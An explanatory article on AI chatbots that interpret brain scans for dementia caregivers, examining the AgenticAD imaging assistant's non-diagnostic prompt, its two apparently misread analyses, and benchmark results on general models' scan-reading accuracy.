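# AI assistants that explain brain scans to dementia caregivers: keeping them from diagnosing, and the risks that remain

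## Brain scans, dementia and the assistants people show them to

AI assistants that explain brain scans are chatbots that take a picture of a scan with a typed question and reply in everyday language. Most people use a general product such as ChatGPT or Claude. Some developers also offer narrower versions for the families of people with dementia, such as the AgenticAD imaging assistant. These versions have a non-diagnostic limit, which means they may describe and explain a scan but may not say what disease the person has. The typical user is a caregiver, meaning a relative or friend who looks after a person with dementia and is not a health professional. How much the limit protects caregivers depends partly on the software and partly on how little a brain scan alone can establish about dementia.

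### Dementia and its diagnosis

Dementia is a syndrome, a set of symptoms that several diseases can cause. Doctors use the word when a person's memory, reasoning or language has declined enough to disrupt daily life. Treder, Lee and Tsvetanov (2024) report in *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* that more than 55 million people have dementia, with about 10 million new diagnoses a year.

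Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause of dementia. Its damage often starts in the hippocampus, a small curved structure on the inner side of each temporal lobe that the brain needs to form new memories. Vascular dementia follows damage to the brain's blood vessels and tends to affect judgment and planning. In dementia with Lewy bodies, clumps of protein build up in the brain, and people may see things that are not there or move stiffly, as in Parkinson's disease. Frontotemporal dementia often begins between 45 and 60 and can change someone's personality before anyone notices a memory problem. Many people have more than one of these diseases. Spichak (2026), in *How AI Could Help Doctors Diagnose the Right Dementia*, reports that most people who develop dementia have a mixture of abnormal proteins in the brain, and that doctors often mistake the Lewy body form for Alzheimer's.

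No single test can settle whether a living person's dementia is caused by Alzheimer's. According to Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) in *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease*, clinicians combine cognitive tests, brain imaging, markers in the spinal fluid and scans for amyloid, one of the proteins that define the disease. They also take a history, usually from the caregiver as well as the patient, and examine how the person walks, moves and speaks. They use ordinary blood tests to check for treatable problems that can cloud thinking, such as an underactive thyroid or a lack of vitamin B12.

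The meaning of a brain scan depends on the patient's history and symptoms. Small hippocampi on a 74-year-old woman's MRI support a diagnosis of Alzheimer's if her daughter describes two years of worsening forgetfulness and cognitive tests are consistent with that, but they may mean very little if she was scanned after a fall and has no complaints. Families who upload a scan to an assistant usually provide almost none of this context. *Large language models for neurology* (Wunsch and Hier, 2026) notes that neurological reasoning rests on subtle bedside findings, and that a language model can work only with what somebody has recorded.

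### What the scans show

Computed tomography (CT) sends X-rays through the head from many angles and builds a grey picture of the inside in which denser material looks brighter. It takes minutes, most hospitals have it, and it is good at finding fresh bleeding, large strokes and enlarged fluid spaces. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnet and radio waves. It takes longer, and some people with metal implants cannot have it, but it distinguishes soft tissues far better. One MRI visit also produces several sequences, each with its own contrast. T1 images show anatomy well, and FLAIR images make damaged white matter stand out.

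CT and MRI show the brain's structure, while positron emission tomography (PET) shows its chemistry. For a PET scan, a technician injects a slightly radioactive tracer and the scanner maps where it collects. FDG, a tracer that behaves like sugar, shows metabolism, which is roughly how hard each region is working. Amyloid tracers show whether the protein plaques of Alzheimer's are present. A family can easily come home with two scans that measure different things, a grey MRI and a PET scan in bright false colours.

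Atrophy is shrinkage of brain tissue. On a scan, it is most noticeable from the fluid that fills the space left behind. The grooves on the brain's surface widen, and the ventricles, the fluid-filled chambers in the middle, grow. The fluid is dark on CT and T1-weighted MRI, so an atrophied brain looks loose inside its skull. Early on, Alzheimer's tends to shrink the hippocampus and the areas around it, while frontotemporal dementia tends to shrink the frontal lobes and the tips of the temporal lobes. But these patterns overlap, and every brain loses volume with age.

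White-matter change is damage to the nerve fibers that connect brain regions, mostly from disease of the brain's smallest blood vessels. It appears on FLAIR images as bright spots or as bright caps around the ventricles, and on CT as a faint dark haze. Many older people with no cognitive trouble have some. Radiologists often use visual scales to grade white-matter change (Fazekas, 0 to 3) and shrinkage around the hippocampus (Scheltens, 0 to 4). Reports can include either score without explaining it.

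Clinicians order a scan partly to look for causes other than a degenerative disease. A tumour or a slow bleed between the skull and the brain after a forgotten bump on the head can cause confusion. In normal pressure hydrocephalus, fluid builds up in the ventricles and impairs walking, bladder control and thinking, and a surgeon can sometimes improve these symptoms by draining it. A report that finds no mass or bleeding may therefore fully answer the doctor's question but leave the family's unanswered, and a normal scan does not rule out dementia.

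### From a stack of slices to one picture

A CT or MRI examination produces stacks of images, each image showing one thin layer of the head. A single pass makes one stack, called a series. An MRI examination contains several series in different contrasts and from different directions, often hundreds of images in all. The radiologist scrolls through them, adjusts the brightness to bring out bone, blood or brain, compares them with earlier scans and reads the referring doctor's note.

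Hospitals provide scans in a format that chatbots do not accept. *Medical Imaging*, the manual of a software project for storing health records, describes the usual export as a zip file of frames in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, often without file extensions and with a few JPEG previews. OpenAI's current image guide for developers lists PNG, JPEG, WEBP and non-animated GIF as accepted formats, and Anthropic's *Vision*, the equivalent guide for Claude, lists the same four. A caregiver without special software will therefore photograph the screen or send one of the previews.

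An image of a single slice leaves out much of the information in a brain scan. A dark spot might be a small old stroke or the edge of a normal groove, and the slices above and below would show which. If the head was slightly tilted in the scanner, one slice cuts the two hippocampi at different levels, and one looks smaller when it isn't. Brain images conventionally show the patient's left side on the right, but a cropped photograph doesn't indicate this. A CT scanner records far more shades of gray than a JPEG can hold, so whoever saved the file has already chosen which tissues are easy to see.

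A DICOM file stores the patient's age, the scan date and the sequence name in its header, but neither company's models receive metadata from an image. The model gets these details only if they are visible in the picture or the caregiver types them in.

Sending more pictures helps, but the number is limited. Anthropic's Claude app allows 20 images per message. Developers can send up to 600 images per request to most Claude models and 1,500 to OpenAI, so an assistant built to explain scans could in principle pass on a whole examination after converting the files. An animated GIF that scrolls through the brain doesn't get around the limit, because Claude uses only the first frame.

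Photographing a printed sheet of slices loses detail. Anthropic's older models shrink a photograph of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels to 1,269 by 952 before processing it. If the sheet holds twenty slices in five columns, each slice ends up about 250 pixels wide, compared with the 512 a CT scanner typically produces. Newer Claude models keep the photograph at full size.

### How a model turns a scan into sentences

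A large language model learns during training to predict which token, a word or part of a word, is likely to come next. It answers a prompt, which is the user's question or instruction, by predicting one token after another. A multimodal model takes images as well as text and answers in text. Usually, a component called a vision encoder cuts the image into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers, which the language model processes alongside the words.

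OpenAI divides images into patches 32 pixels on a side, so a CT slice 512 pixels square becomes 16 × 16 = 256 patches, which the company counts as 308 tokens after applying a multiplier of 1.2. Anthropic's patches are 28 pixels on a side, so the same slice becomes 19 × 19 = 361 patches. If the slice spans 25 centimetres, each of OpenAI's patches covers about 1.6 centimetres of head, and a hippocampus in cross-section fits into one or two of them. Dividing the image loses no information, but converting each patch into a list of numbers may. No step in this process measures the hippocampus or compares it with those of healthy people of the same age, unless a developer adds a separate tool that does so.

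A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives the model before the user writes anything. It might set the tone, name the audience and forbid a diagnosis. It enters the context window, the limited amount of material that the model can process at once, together with the user's question and the image tokens. The system prompt changes which answers are likely but doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can still produce anything about Alzheimer's that it could produce before. A developer who tells the model not to diagnose therefore still has to test whether it follows that instruction.

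The specialised software that some hospitals use is different from a general chatbot. At the Mayo Clinic, David Jones and his team developed StateViewer from the FDG-PET scans of more than 3,600 older adults, who were either healthy or had one of nine dementias. According to Spichak, it identified the right type with 88 percent accuracy, and radiologists who had its results were over three times as likely to reach the correct diagnosis. StateViewer handles one kind of scan and passes its result to a specialist, while a general chatbot accepts any picture and answers the family directly. StateViewer's good results are therefore almost no guide to how well a chatbot would do.

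### Four tasks that look alike

Suppose a 76-year-old man has had an MRI. The radiologist reported mild general volume loss, a Scheltens grade of 2 on the left and 1 on the right, a Fazekas grade of 2, and no mass or bleeding. The man's son could ask a chatbot for four different things.

He could ask what a hippocampus is. The answer is the same for everybody, he can check it in any textbook, and the model doesn't need the scan to give it. The model could use the scan only as an illustration, and pointing to the right spot would still take some skill in reading images.

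The son could paste in the report and ask what it means in plain words. A radiologist has already looked at the images, so the assistant's task is closer to translation. The assistant might still make "mild" sound frightening, or add a cause that the radiologist left out on purpose, but the son or the doctor can check the explanation against the report.

If he has no report yet, he may upload a slice of the scan and ask what it shows. The model then has to find the structures, estimate their size and select what to mention, and nobody has checked the result. It could swap left and right or miss a bleed. It could also describe shrinkage that isn't there, as fluently as it gave the textbook answer about the hippocampus.

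A caregiver may also ask whether his father has Alzheimer's. Answering that requires the father's history, cognitive test results and other clinical information that the image doesn't contain.

A non-diagnostic limit forbids only the last of these. It still lets an assistant describe an unreported image, so the assistant can obey the rule and badly mislead the son. An assistant can also easily cross the limit by accident. If it says that the left hippocampus looks small and then lists a few diseases in which this happens, it implies a diagnosis without stating one.

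The limited published research fits the division between explaining and diagnosing fairly well. Adiniaev and colleagues reviewed eleven studies of language models in Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment, a lesser decline that often precedes Alzheimer's. The models were rated highest for educating patients and caregivers and for pulling test scores out of clinical notes, and lowest for diagnosis and choosing treatment. But the education studies tested written questions and answers, several with models as old as GPT-3.5, and the two imaging studies tested models that researchers had retrained to sort scans into categories. None of the eleven examined caregivers showing scans to a general chatbot. Mayo Clinic's *Thinking about AI to diagnose symptoms?* similarly recommends that the public use AI to understand medical terms and prepare for appointments, but not to work out what is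 wrong.

### Who asks, and with which products

Many people already ask chatbots medical questions. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, 34 percent said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter use them to find out what is causing symptoms, 22 percent to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, and 20 percent to understand lab results. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports a similar figure, 32 percent over the past year. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) cites another KFF poll in which 29 percent did so at least monthly. Among Pew's chatbot health users, 95 percent found the information at least somewhat helpful, though this measures satisfaction rather than accuracy.

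Many dementia caregivers are the patient's spouse or adult child, so age differences in chatbot use matter. Pew found that 17 percent of people aged 65 and over use chatbots for health, compared with 32 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 44 percent of adults under 30. The gap may be closing, since NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest increases among people aged 45 and older and among first-time users.

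The companies' own counts are larger. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. *Health Check*, by Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah at Microsoft, analysed over half a million health conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot from January 2026. In 10.9 percent of the questions, people wanted help interpreting symptoms or understanding laboratory or imaging results. Of the conversations about symptoms and managing conditions, one in seven was on behalf of someone else, often a child, an ageing parent or a partner.

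The figures support the claim that caregivers ask chatbots about other people's results, but it is unknown how many of them upload brain scans. Pew's eight reasons include lab results but not imaging, and Microsoft's category combines imaging with symptoms and blood tests.

As of late 2026, ChatGPT and Claude both accept uploaded pictures, including scans saved as JPEGs. Companies have also begun to connect chatbots to medical records, which may bring in a radiologist's written report without the images. OpenAI opened Health in ChatGPT to US users in July 2026. CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare* describes a similar connection for paying Claude subscribers in the US, and Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot Health* announced one that would start with a waiting list. Healthcare Dive reported that Amazon has extended its health chatbot to all US customers.

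These record connections suit caregivers poorly. OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, says the service is for the user's own records, and that anyone exploring another person's information should use a separate account or a separate project with uploaded files. A daughter with her mother's scan would therefore go back to uploading it.

OpenAI and Anthropic let users upload brain scans, but both advise against using their models to interpret them. OpenAI tells developers that its models are "not suitable" for specialised medical images like CT scans, and Anthropic describes Claude as "not designed to interpret" complex scans such as CTs or MRIs. These warnings are in technical guides that few caregivers will ever open. OpenAI's list of limitations also says that its system blocks CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, but it mentions no block for CT scans.

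## How a prompt turns a scan reader into an educational tool

A developer can build an assistant that explains brain scans to families without training a model, by writing English instructions for a general multimodal model and putting a web page in front of it. AgenticAD takes this approach and includes two of its assistant's scan analyses in full, so readers can compare the instructions, as the paper describes them, with the answers a family would have seen.

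### The parts of the imaging assistant

*AgenticAD* (Bazgir, Habibdoust and colleagues, 2025) describes eight AI agents for Alzheimer's care, which are programs that combine a language model with tools such as web search. One drafts care plans, and another answers questions about uploaded documents. A third, the imaging assistant, accepts a picture of a brain scan and returns a written analysis, which the researchers intend as education rather than a clinical reading.

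The imaging assistant is built from three off-the-shelf parts. Google's multimodal model Gemini takes in the image and writes the answer. The search engine DuckDuckGo supplies web results when the model calls it. Agno, an open-source framework for building agents, connects the two and passes the instructions to Gemini. Bazgir and colleagues don't say exactly which version of Gemini the assistant uses, but a closely related agent in the same project ran on gemini-2.0-flash-exp, an experimental model from December 2024.

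None of these parts is medical. Agno's *Image input*, a page of sample code for developers, connects the same version of Gemini to the same search engine and prompts it to describe a photograph of a church in Kraków and give the latest news about it. A developer could replace the photograph with an MRI and the prompt with a few lines of English about dementia, and the program would return a scan analysis.

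The assistant's web page has an upload box and a button labelled "Analyze Image". The published screens show no field for a question or for the patient's age, symptoms or history, so every analysis starts from the picture alone, without the history a doctor would use to interpret it.

### Five steps, but no printed prompt

Bazgir and colleagues describe a "safety-oriented" system prompt with five steps. The model should identify the type of scan, describe what it observes in qualitative terms, discuss how this might relate to dementia without diagnosing, list red-flag symptoms, and explain the result in language caregivers can follow. A red flag is a symptom or scan finding that calls for urgent medical attention.

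Some of these steps depend on the image much more than others. A list of red-flag symptoms, such as sudden weakness or trouble speaking, could be the same for every family, so a developer could write it once and have a doctor check it. Identifying and describing the scan requires the model to read the image correctly, and no prompt can guarantee that.

The step about dementia is awkward because it tells the model to connect a person's scan with dementia without saying which disease they have. The model can easily do both by naming several diseases rather than choosing one, but a family already worried about Alzheimer's may read a short list with Alzheimer's at the top as an implied diagnosis.

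The paper paraphrases the prompt as five steps but doesn't include its text, and small differences in wording matter. A ban on "assigning a diagnosis" still allows a list of possible diseases, which a ban on naming any disease the user hasn't mentioned would rule out. Anyone who wanted to repeat the test, or find out whether a stricter rule would have changed the answers, would have to write a new prompt without knowing how closely it matched the original.

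Bazgir and colleagues show part of the prompt for their Multimodal Agent, a closely related program that takes images, audio and video. It instructs the model to give "non-diagnostic" guidance in a brief for caregivers. This gives little protection, because the prompt sits in a text box labelled as customisable and a caregiver could delete "non-diagnostic". The program also assembles some instructions automatically from settings such as the intended audience, and those might still keep the model from diagnosing.

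### A template that asks for a diagnosis

The imaging assistant's page is titled "Medical Imaging Diagnosis Agent". A template with the same name is in *Awesome LLM Apps*, Unwind AI's collection of small AI programs, which Shubham Saboo maintains for other developers to copy and adapt. An app with this title is also public on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and software, and its code contains the whole prompt.

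That prompt describes the model as a highly skilled medical imaging expert and specifies five headings for its answer: "Image Type & Region", "Key Findings", "Diagnostic Assessment", "Patient-Friendly Explanation" and "Research Context". AgenticAD's two analyses have the same headings in the same order, except that "Diagnostic Assessment" has become "Diagnostic Assessment (Non-diagnostic)". The upload box label and button text are also the same, and the reminder under the answer differs by a few words.

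| Part of the answer | What the template asks for | What AgenticAD's two analyses contain |
|---|---|---|
| Image type and region | Type of scan, body region, image quality | The same |
| Key findings | Abnormalities, measurements where relevant, a severity rating | Abnormalities and a severity rating, no measurements |
| Diagnostic assessment | A primary diagnosis with a confidence level, then alternatives in order of likelihood | A list of possible diseases, with no confidence level or stated ranking |
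| Plain-language explanation | Simple wording for the patient | Simple wording, addressed to the patient |
| Research context | Literature, treatment protocols and links from a web search | General remarks and names of sources, no treatment protocols |
| Red-flag symptoms | Not requested | None |

Bazgir and colleagues credit no template, and their paper's seven references are all to research articles. The match between the two sets of screens and headings therefore doesn't prove that one came from the other. But the resemblance extends beyond the imaging assistant. Mintlify's *Starter agents*, a guide to the collection, describes counterparts to at least four more of AgenticAD's eight agents. One is a research program that divides its work between a Triage Agent, a Research Agent and an Editor Agent, the same names AgenticAD uses. Another is a data analyst built with Agno and the DuckDB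 database.

The collection's licence allows developers to copy its templates, and copying is common. oosmetrics' *Shubhamsaboo/awesome-llm-apps* (2026) lists 14,640 forks, or copies that developers had made for their own use, by 8 March 2026. These cover the whole collection, and most of those developers probably never opened the imaging program. If developers make educational scan readers by editing diagnostic ones, it matters which lines they edit.

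### What a few changed lines alter

The most useful change is removing the confidence level. A language model will supply a figure like "85 percent" if a prompt asks for one, but the template has no step that compares such figures with confirmed diagnoses. A caregiver who read that her husband had Alzheimer's with 85 percent confidence would see a number with no known relation to how often the model is right. AgenticAD's analyses contain no such number and describe a disease as something that "could" explain the picture.

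The effect of removing the ranking is harder to judge. Without a "primary diagnosis", a family has no single disease to focus on. But if an answer names Alzheimer's, stroke and a tumour without ranking them as a radiologist would, the reader can't tell a remote possibility from a probable one. Many people will assume that the first disease listed is the most likely, and worry most about the worst one. An explanation of the visible structures with some questions for the doctor, and no diseases named, would suit a caregiver better than either version.

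The word "educational" changes very little and doesn't show what a program will tell a family, because the diagnostic template already has it. The app on Hugging Face calls for a primary diagnosis, yet its sidebar has a disclaimer that the system is not a clinician, that its answer does not replace medical advice, and that the tool is for "educational and informational purposes only". On Mintlify, the same phrase appears a few lines below a description of the template as a "medical imaging diagnosis expert".

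The edits also don't change how well the model reads scans. Each program receives one image and no patient history. If Gemini reports a lesion that isn't there, the educational prompt produces a cautious discussion of it rather than the confident wrong diagnosis the diagnostic prompt would give. That is better, but the family still comes away believing in the lesion. The educational version also keeps the severity rating, and "moderate to severe" is a clinical judgment even without a disease name.

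Both programs' upload boxes list DICOM, the standard format for hospital scans, as an accepted format. But the template's code opens every upload with Pillow, an image library that can't read DICOM, so a real hospital file would most likely cause an error. Bazgir and colleagues may have fixed this in their version, but they tested it only with JPEGs.

### The first analysis: one patient or two brains?

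The file in the first test was called "3-alzheimers-brain-pasieka.jpg". The assistant described it as a coronal image, a vertical slice that runs from ear to ear, and said it was "likely" an MRI or PET scan. Its main finding was that the left hemisphere had a mixture of blue, green and red, while the right was mostly blue. It interpreted the colours as levels of brain activity or metabolism and called the asymmetry "moderate to severe".

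It then listed Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia, stroke and tumour under the heading "Diagnostic Assessment (Non-diagnostic)". It recommended assessing language and movement, and said the asymmetry should prompt "urgent clinical attention". The plain-language part began, "This image is a scan of your brain."

The image was probably an illustration rather than a scan of a real brain. The agency Science Photo Library distributes Alfred Pasieka's science illustrations, several of which compare a brain with Alzheimer's to a healthy one. Pasieka's *Artwork Of Alzheimer's Diseased Brain Vs Normal Metal Print* shows a computer graphic of a coronal slice through an Alzheimer's patient's brain on the left and a normal brain on the right. Media Storehouse's *Alzheimers brain* has the diseased side in brown, and its *Alzheimers brain, computer artwork* has a version in red, laid over an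 MRI of a head. Macmillan's *The Alzheimer Brain*, a textbook illustration, makes the same comparison and shows the plaques and tangles in red.

This identification is inferred mainly from the file name, which fits the order of number, title and artist that the same print seller uses to list Pasieka's *White Matter Fibres Of The Human Brain #7 Art Print*. The assistant's description of a coronal slice in false colours, with two strikingly different sides, also fits, but it doesn't establish which version of the graphic the researchers used.

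If the inference is right, almost every statement in the analysis is wrong. The picture is a teaching illustration of two brains, not an MRI or PET scan of one person. An illustrator chose its colours, so they don't measure activity. The two sides do differ, but only because they show different brains. Alzheimer's does belong on the list, but the assistant included it because it mistook the illustration for a scan of one patient with an asymmetric brain.

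The assistant may also have mixed up left and right. The captions labeled the brain on the left of the picture as diseased, and the assistant placed the abnormality in the left hemisphere. On a real scan in the usual mirrored layout, the damage would have been in the right hemisphere, and the advice to check the patient's language would have been based on the wrong hemisphere.

Even if the file had contained one patient's scan, the answer would still have been weak. The meaning of a coloured patch depends on whether the picture is an MRI or a PET scan, and the assistant interpreted the colours without determining which it was.

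Bazgir and colleagues' Multimodal Agent did better with a similar picture. It explained that the top row of brain scans represented a normal brain and the bottom row a brain with amyloid plaques. The picture probably had labels, since the answer puts "normal" in quotation marks, and reading a label is easier than noticing that two halves don't belong together. The instructions may also explain part of the difference. The diagnostic template refers to "the patient's medical image", which implies a single patient. If AgenticAD's unpublished prompt kept that phrase, it made the mistake more likely.

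A son might well upload a comparison picture from a website or a photo of a hospital leaflet and ask whether it looks like his father's scan. None of the five steps tells the model to check first that the upload is a scan of a single person. The closest step is to identify the type of scan, which presupposes that the picture is a scan. A developer could add this check to the prompt or, more reliably, run it as a separate filter before the model writes anything.

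### The second analysis: a lesion and a list

The second file's name, "800wm.jpg", could stand for an 800-pixel watermarked preview from a picture library, though that is a guess. The assistant identified the image as a coronal MRI and said its colouring was unusual. It reported a large, well-defined abnormal area in the left frontal lobe and again chose "moderate to severe".

The answer listed stroke, tumour, demyelinating disease (in which nerve fibers lose their insulating coat) and encephalitis (an inflammation of the brain) as possible causes. None of these is a typical degenerative dementia, and the answer never mentions dementia. A large frontal lesion might reasonably take priority over dementia, but the result is odd for a tool meant to teach families about Alzheimer's. A caregiver who uploads a scan to learn about memory loss gets a list of four alarming diseases and no explanation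 of how they relate to it.

The web search made the answer more frightening. The assistant had already listed a "slow-growing tumor" as a possible cause. After searching for large frontal lobe lesions, it added that glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, can look like this. That is true of frontal lesions in general and would be useful to a medical student, but the search was based on the model's own description of the picture, so the results couldn't show whether the lesion existed.

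The analyses fall short of Bazgir and colleagues' claim that the search draws on vetted sources and makes the analysis more transparent and trustworthy. The first attributes its general remarks to sources including Wikipedia. The second gives no source for its three remarks about frontal lesions. It mentions the limitations of the search, then suggests the Radiology Society of North America, the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke and the Mayo Clinic as places to look. A caregiver could easily mistake the names of these respected institutions for backing, though none of them has seen the scan.

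Both analyses technically obey the non-diagnostic limit, since neither tells the reader that the patient has a particular disease and both advise seeing a professional. Bazgir and colleagues cite the section headed "Diagnostic Assessment (Non-diagnostic)" as an example of their guardrail working. Yet under that heading the assistant names four diseases in response to one picture, which is roughly what a radiologist does in a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a finding. If the limit permits this, it mainly restricts wording, because the assistant can still say "this could be a tumour" as long as it doesn't say "this is a tumour".

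### The missing red flags

Neither analysis lists red-flag symptoms, although listing them was one of the five steps. Bazgir and colleagues describe their published outputs as unabridged, so they presumably didn't cut the list. Both analyses describe the scan finding as urgent, but a caregiver couldn't learn from them which changes in the patient, such as sudden confusion or new weakness, mean that she should get help at once.

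The model may have skipped the step twice, but it seems more likely that the prompt in use differed from the description. The researchers write that their prompt dictated a five-part analysis, and both answers have exactly the template's five parts, none of which covers red-flag symptoms. The description also says the explanation is for caregivers, but both answers address the patient about "your brain", as the template's "Patient-Friendly Explanation" would lead a model to do. That wording is confusing if somebody other than the patient uploads the scan, and it could distress a person with dementia who reads it over a relative's shoulder.

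The technology could produce the safety advice for caregivers that the specialised version left out. The Multimodal Agent, which had no particular focus on scans, listed red flags in both of its published answers, including difficulty speaking and injuries from falls. A fixed list on the web page, shown regardless of the model's output, would have prevented the omission.

In the first answer, the assessment section calls for urgent attention. But the plain-language explanation, the part a worried relative is most likely to read, only recommends seeing a doctor for more tests, without indicating how soon.

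### What counted as success

Bazgir and colleagues report that the assistant "successfully processed" both images. They write that in the first test it "correctly identified the likely modality" as a coronal MRI or PET scan and noted the asymmetry as its main finding. If the file was Pasieka's graphic, they counted a misreading as a success.

This could happen because the test had no correct readings to compare the answers with. The paper mentions no radiologist who read the two images, no original reports and no confirmed diagnoses. The researchers could see that the program ran, that the answer had five parts and cautious language, and that the search tool worked. Those are sensible checks for a prototype, but an answer can pass them all and still be wrong about the image, as the first one probably was.

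Even with perfect scoring, two images would have been too few to distinguish a good scan reader from a poor one. An assistant that misreads half of all scans would still get both right a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), and one that misreads three out of four would do so about 6 percent of the time.

The assistant described both pictures as abnormal. The test therefore leaves out scans that show only ordinary ageing, which are very common among families' scans, and can't show how often the assistant would find disease in a healthy brain. The researchers also didn't test whether it would miss a stroke or a bleed in a known location. They report only one answer per image, although a language model can give different answers to the same image on different runs.

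No caregivers took part either, so nobody checked what they would understand after reading that the section on diagnosis was non-diagnostic, or whether they would think their relative had a tumour. The page accepts only a picture, so the test couldn't include the obvious follow-up question, "So is it Alzheimer's?" It therefore doesn't show whether the assistant would still avoid diagnosing if a user pressed it for an answer.

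The researchers present their paper as a blueprint, not a clinical study, and say that these systems need rigorous clinical trials. That description is fair, and the design is worth discussing as a blueprint. But they also conclude that their agents can interpret brain images within a "safety-conscious" and non-diagnostic framework. Two unscored pictures can't establish that the agents interpret scans correctly. On safety, they show only that the model used the cautious phrasing it was told to use.

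### From a misread picture to a care plan

Bazgir and colleagues want the eight agents to work together eventually. One proposal is to pass the imaging assistant's analysis to the Alzheimer's Support Agent, which writes care plans. In their example, if the analysis notes significant involvement of the left hemisphere, the care plan could automatically include monitoring for language problems. In the first test, the imaging assistant did report significant left-hemisphere involvement, but apparently from a picture of two different brains.

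The Support Agent consists of three smaller agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. An Assessment Agent condenses a form listing the person's age, symptoms, medicines and living situation into a clinical summary. A Care Plan Agent uses the summary to propose daily routines, safety measures and next steps. A Follow-up Agent adds a schedule of check-ins, a list of things to track and rules for when to call a doctor.

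Under the proposal, the error would enter at the start of this chain. The Assessment Agent would receive a sentence about an abnormal left hemisphere alongside facts the family knows to be true, such as the person's age. If it didn't also receive the picture, it couldn't detect that the picture was a graphic. The Care Plan Agent would then use the summary to recommend watching for language trouble, and the Follow-up Agent would add that to the caregiver's checklist.

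The mistake could then seem to be confirmed. Trouble finding words is common in Alzheimer's, so a caregiver who watches for it every day will often find it. She might enter it on the form the following month, and the next plan would contain a real symptom and a baseless scan finding that seem to support each other.

Extra attention to someone's speech does little harm in itself. But "stroke" or "tumour" could reach a clinical summary by the same route, and a tired relative or a hurried doctor might take it for something in the medical record. A mistaken report that nothing is wrong could also reach the summary, and a care plan would then leave out a precaution the person needed.

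The warnings are likely to be lost as the text is passed on. In the code on Hugging Face, the web page adds the reminder about professional review below the model's answer, so a program that forwarded only the answer would omit it. AgenticAD's page has a nearly identical reminder in the same place. The model's own hedges, such as "could be related to", are part of the answer and would be forwarded with it, but a summary could easily drop them.

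Bazgir and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They write that the Support Agent depends entirely on what users enter and can't check it against medical records, and they suggest adding secure links to verified patient data. Such a link would help if it delivered the radiologist's report and the care-planning agent used that instead of Gemini's reading. If the system used both, it would need a rule for handling conflicts between them, and the paper doesn't include one.

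The automatic connection is still a plan, but a caregiver can already make it by hand. The Support Agent's form has an optional box for recent evaluations and results, with example text that mentions MRI and CT. A caregiver could paste the five-part analysis of a brain scan there, and the form has no way to record that a chatbot, not a radiologist, wrote it.

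## What general models get right and wrong on brain scans

Two pictures were too few to show how often a general model misreads a brain scan, but other researchers have run much larger tests, with fairly consistent results. General models almost always recognise the type of scan. They are much less reliable at finding an abnormality, and worse still at judging its severity or cause.

Little of this evidence comes from dementia scans. Many of the test images show tumours, strokes or multiple sclerosis, and a model's skill with those may not carry over to the slow, diffuse shrinkage of Alzheimer's. The newest models tested were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger ones since. Current models may well score higher, so the order of difficulty is a better guide to their performance than the exact percentages.

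### Recognising the scan

*NeuroVLM-Bench* (Trojachanec Dineva, Andonov and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 multimodal models on single slices from a collection of 29,538 CT and MRI images. Each image showed a tumour, a stroke, multiple sclerosis, another abnormality such as an abscess or a cyst, or a normal brain. The benchmark had no category for dementia. For each image, the model filled in a form with the scan type, the plane (the direction of the slice), the MRI sequence, the diagnosis and its subtype.

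The researchers scored each field with F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the true cases and most of its positive answers are correct. They averaged F1 across categories, so a rare disease counted as much as a common one.

On the images held back for the final round, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.999 for telling CT from MRI and 0.970 for identifying the imaging plane. GPT-5 Chat scored 0.998 and 0.995. Both did worse at identifying the MRI sequence, with Gemini scoring 0.792 and GPT-5 Chat 0.816. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which took part only in the first round, scored 0.588 on that task. Getting the sequence wrong can make the rest of the explanation wrong too. Fluid is dark on FLAIR and bright on T2, so a model that mistakes a T2 image for FLAIR could describe normal fluid as damaged white matter.

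*BrainTRACE* (Lan, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, used harder questions. It includes 7,273 questions about the brain MRIs of 1,778 patients, each of whom had at least three examinations over time. The correct answers came from radiologists' reports and software measurements, which the models didn't see. The models received sets of slices instead of one picture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

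| Task in Lan and colleagues' test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the type of image | 87.5 | 88.8 | 79.2 | 85.2 |
| Detecting or roughly locating a finding | 42.2 | 40.5 | 14.2 | 49.3 |
| Naming a finding's location | 37.9 | 40.5 | 30.9 | 21.7 |
| Describing its appearance | 40.6 | 39.0 | 22.8 | 29.8 |
| Judging the extent of disease | 15.3 | 10.7 | 8.5 | 19.5 |
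| Answering in free text without a material error | 19.8 | 10.5 | 9.6 | 14.2 |

Claude's scores are an uncertain measure of how well it reads scans, because Lan and colleagues counted refusals and badly formatted answers as wrong. Anthropic also says Claude is not designed to interpret MRIs. On a separate set of questions about the brain in three dimensions, Claude got only 1.2 percent right. Random guessing would probably have done better, so refusals or formatting errors are a more likely explanation than misreading.

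Neither test included PET scans or illustrations, and AgenticAD's assistant mistook what was probably a teaching graphic for one patient's scan. But if a caregiver has an ordinary CT or MRI slice, she can usually rely on a general model to tell her what kind of image it is.

### Locating anatomy

The four models in the table named a finding's location correctly between 22 and 41 percent of the time. These questions were about abnormalities, so a model could fail by missing the abnormality as well as by confusing one lobe with another.

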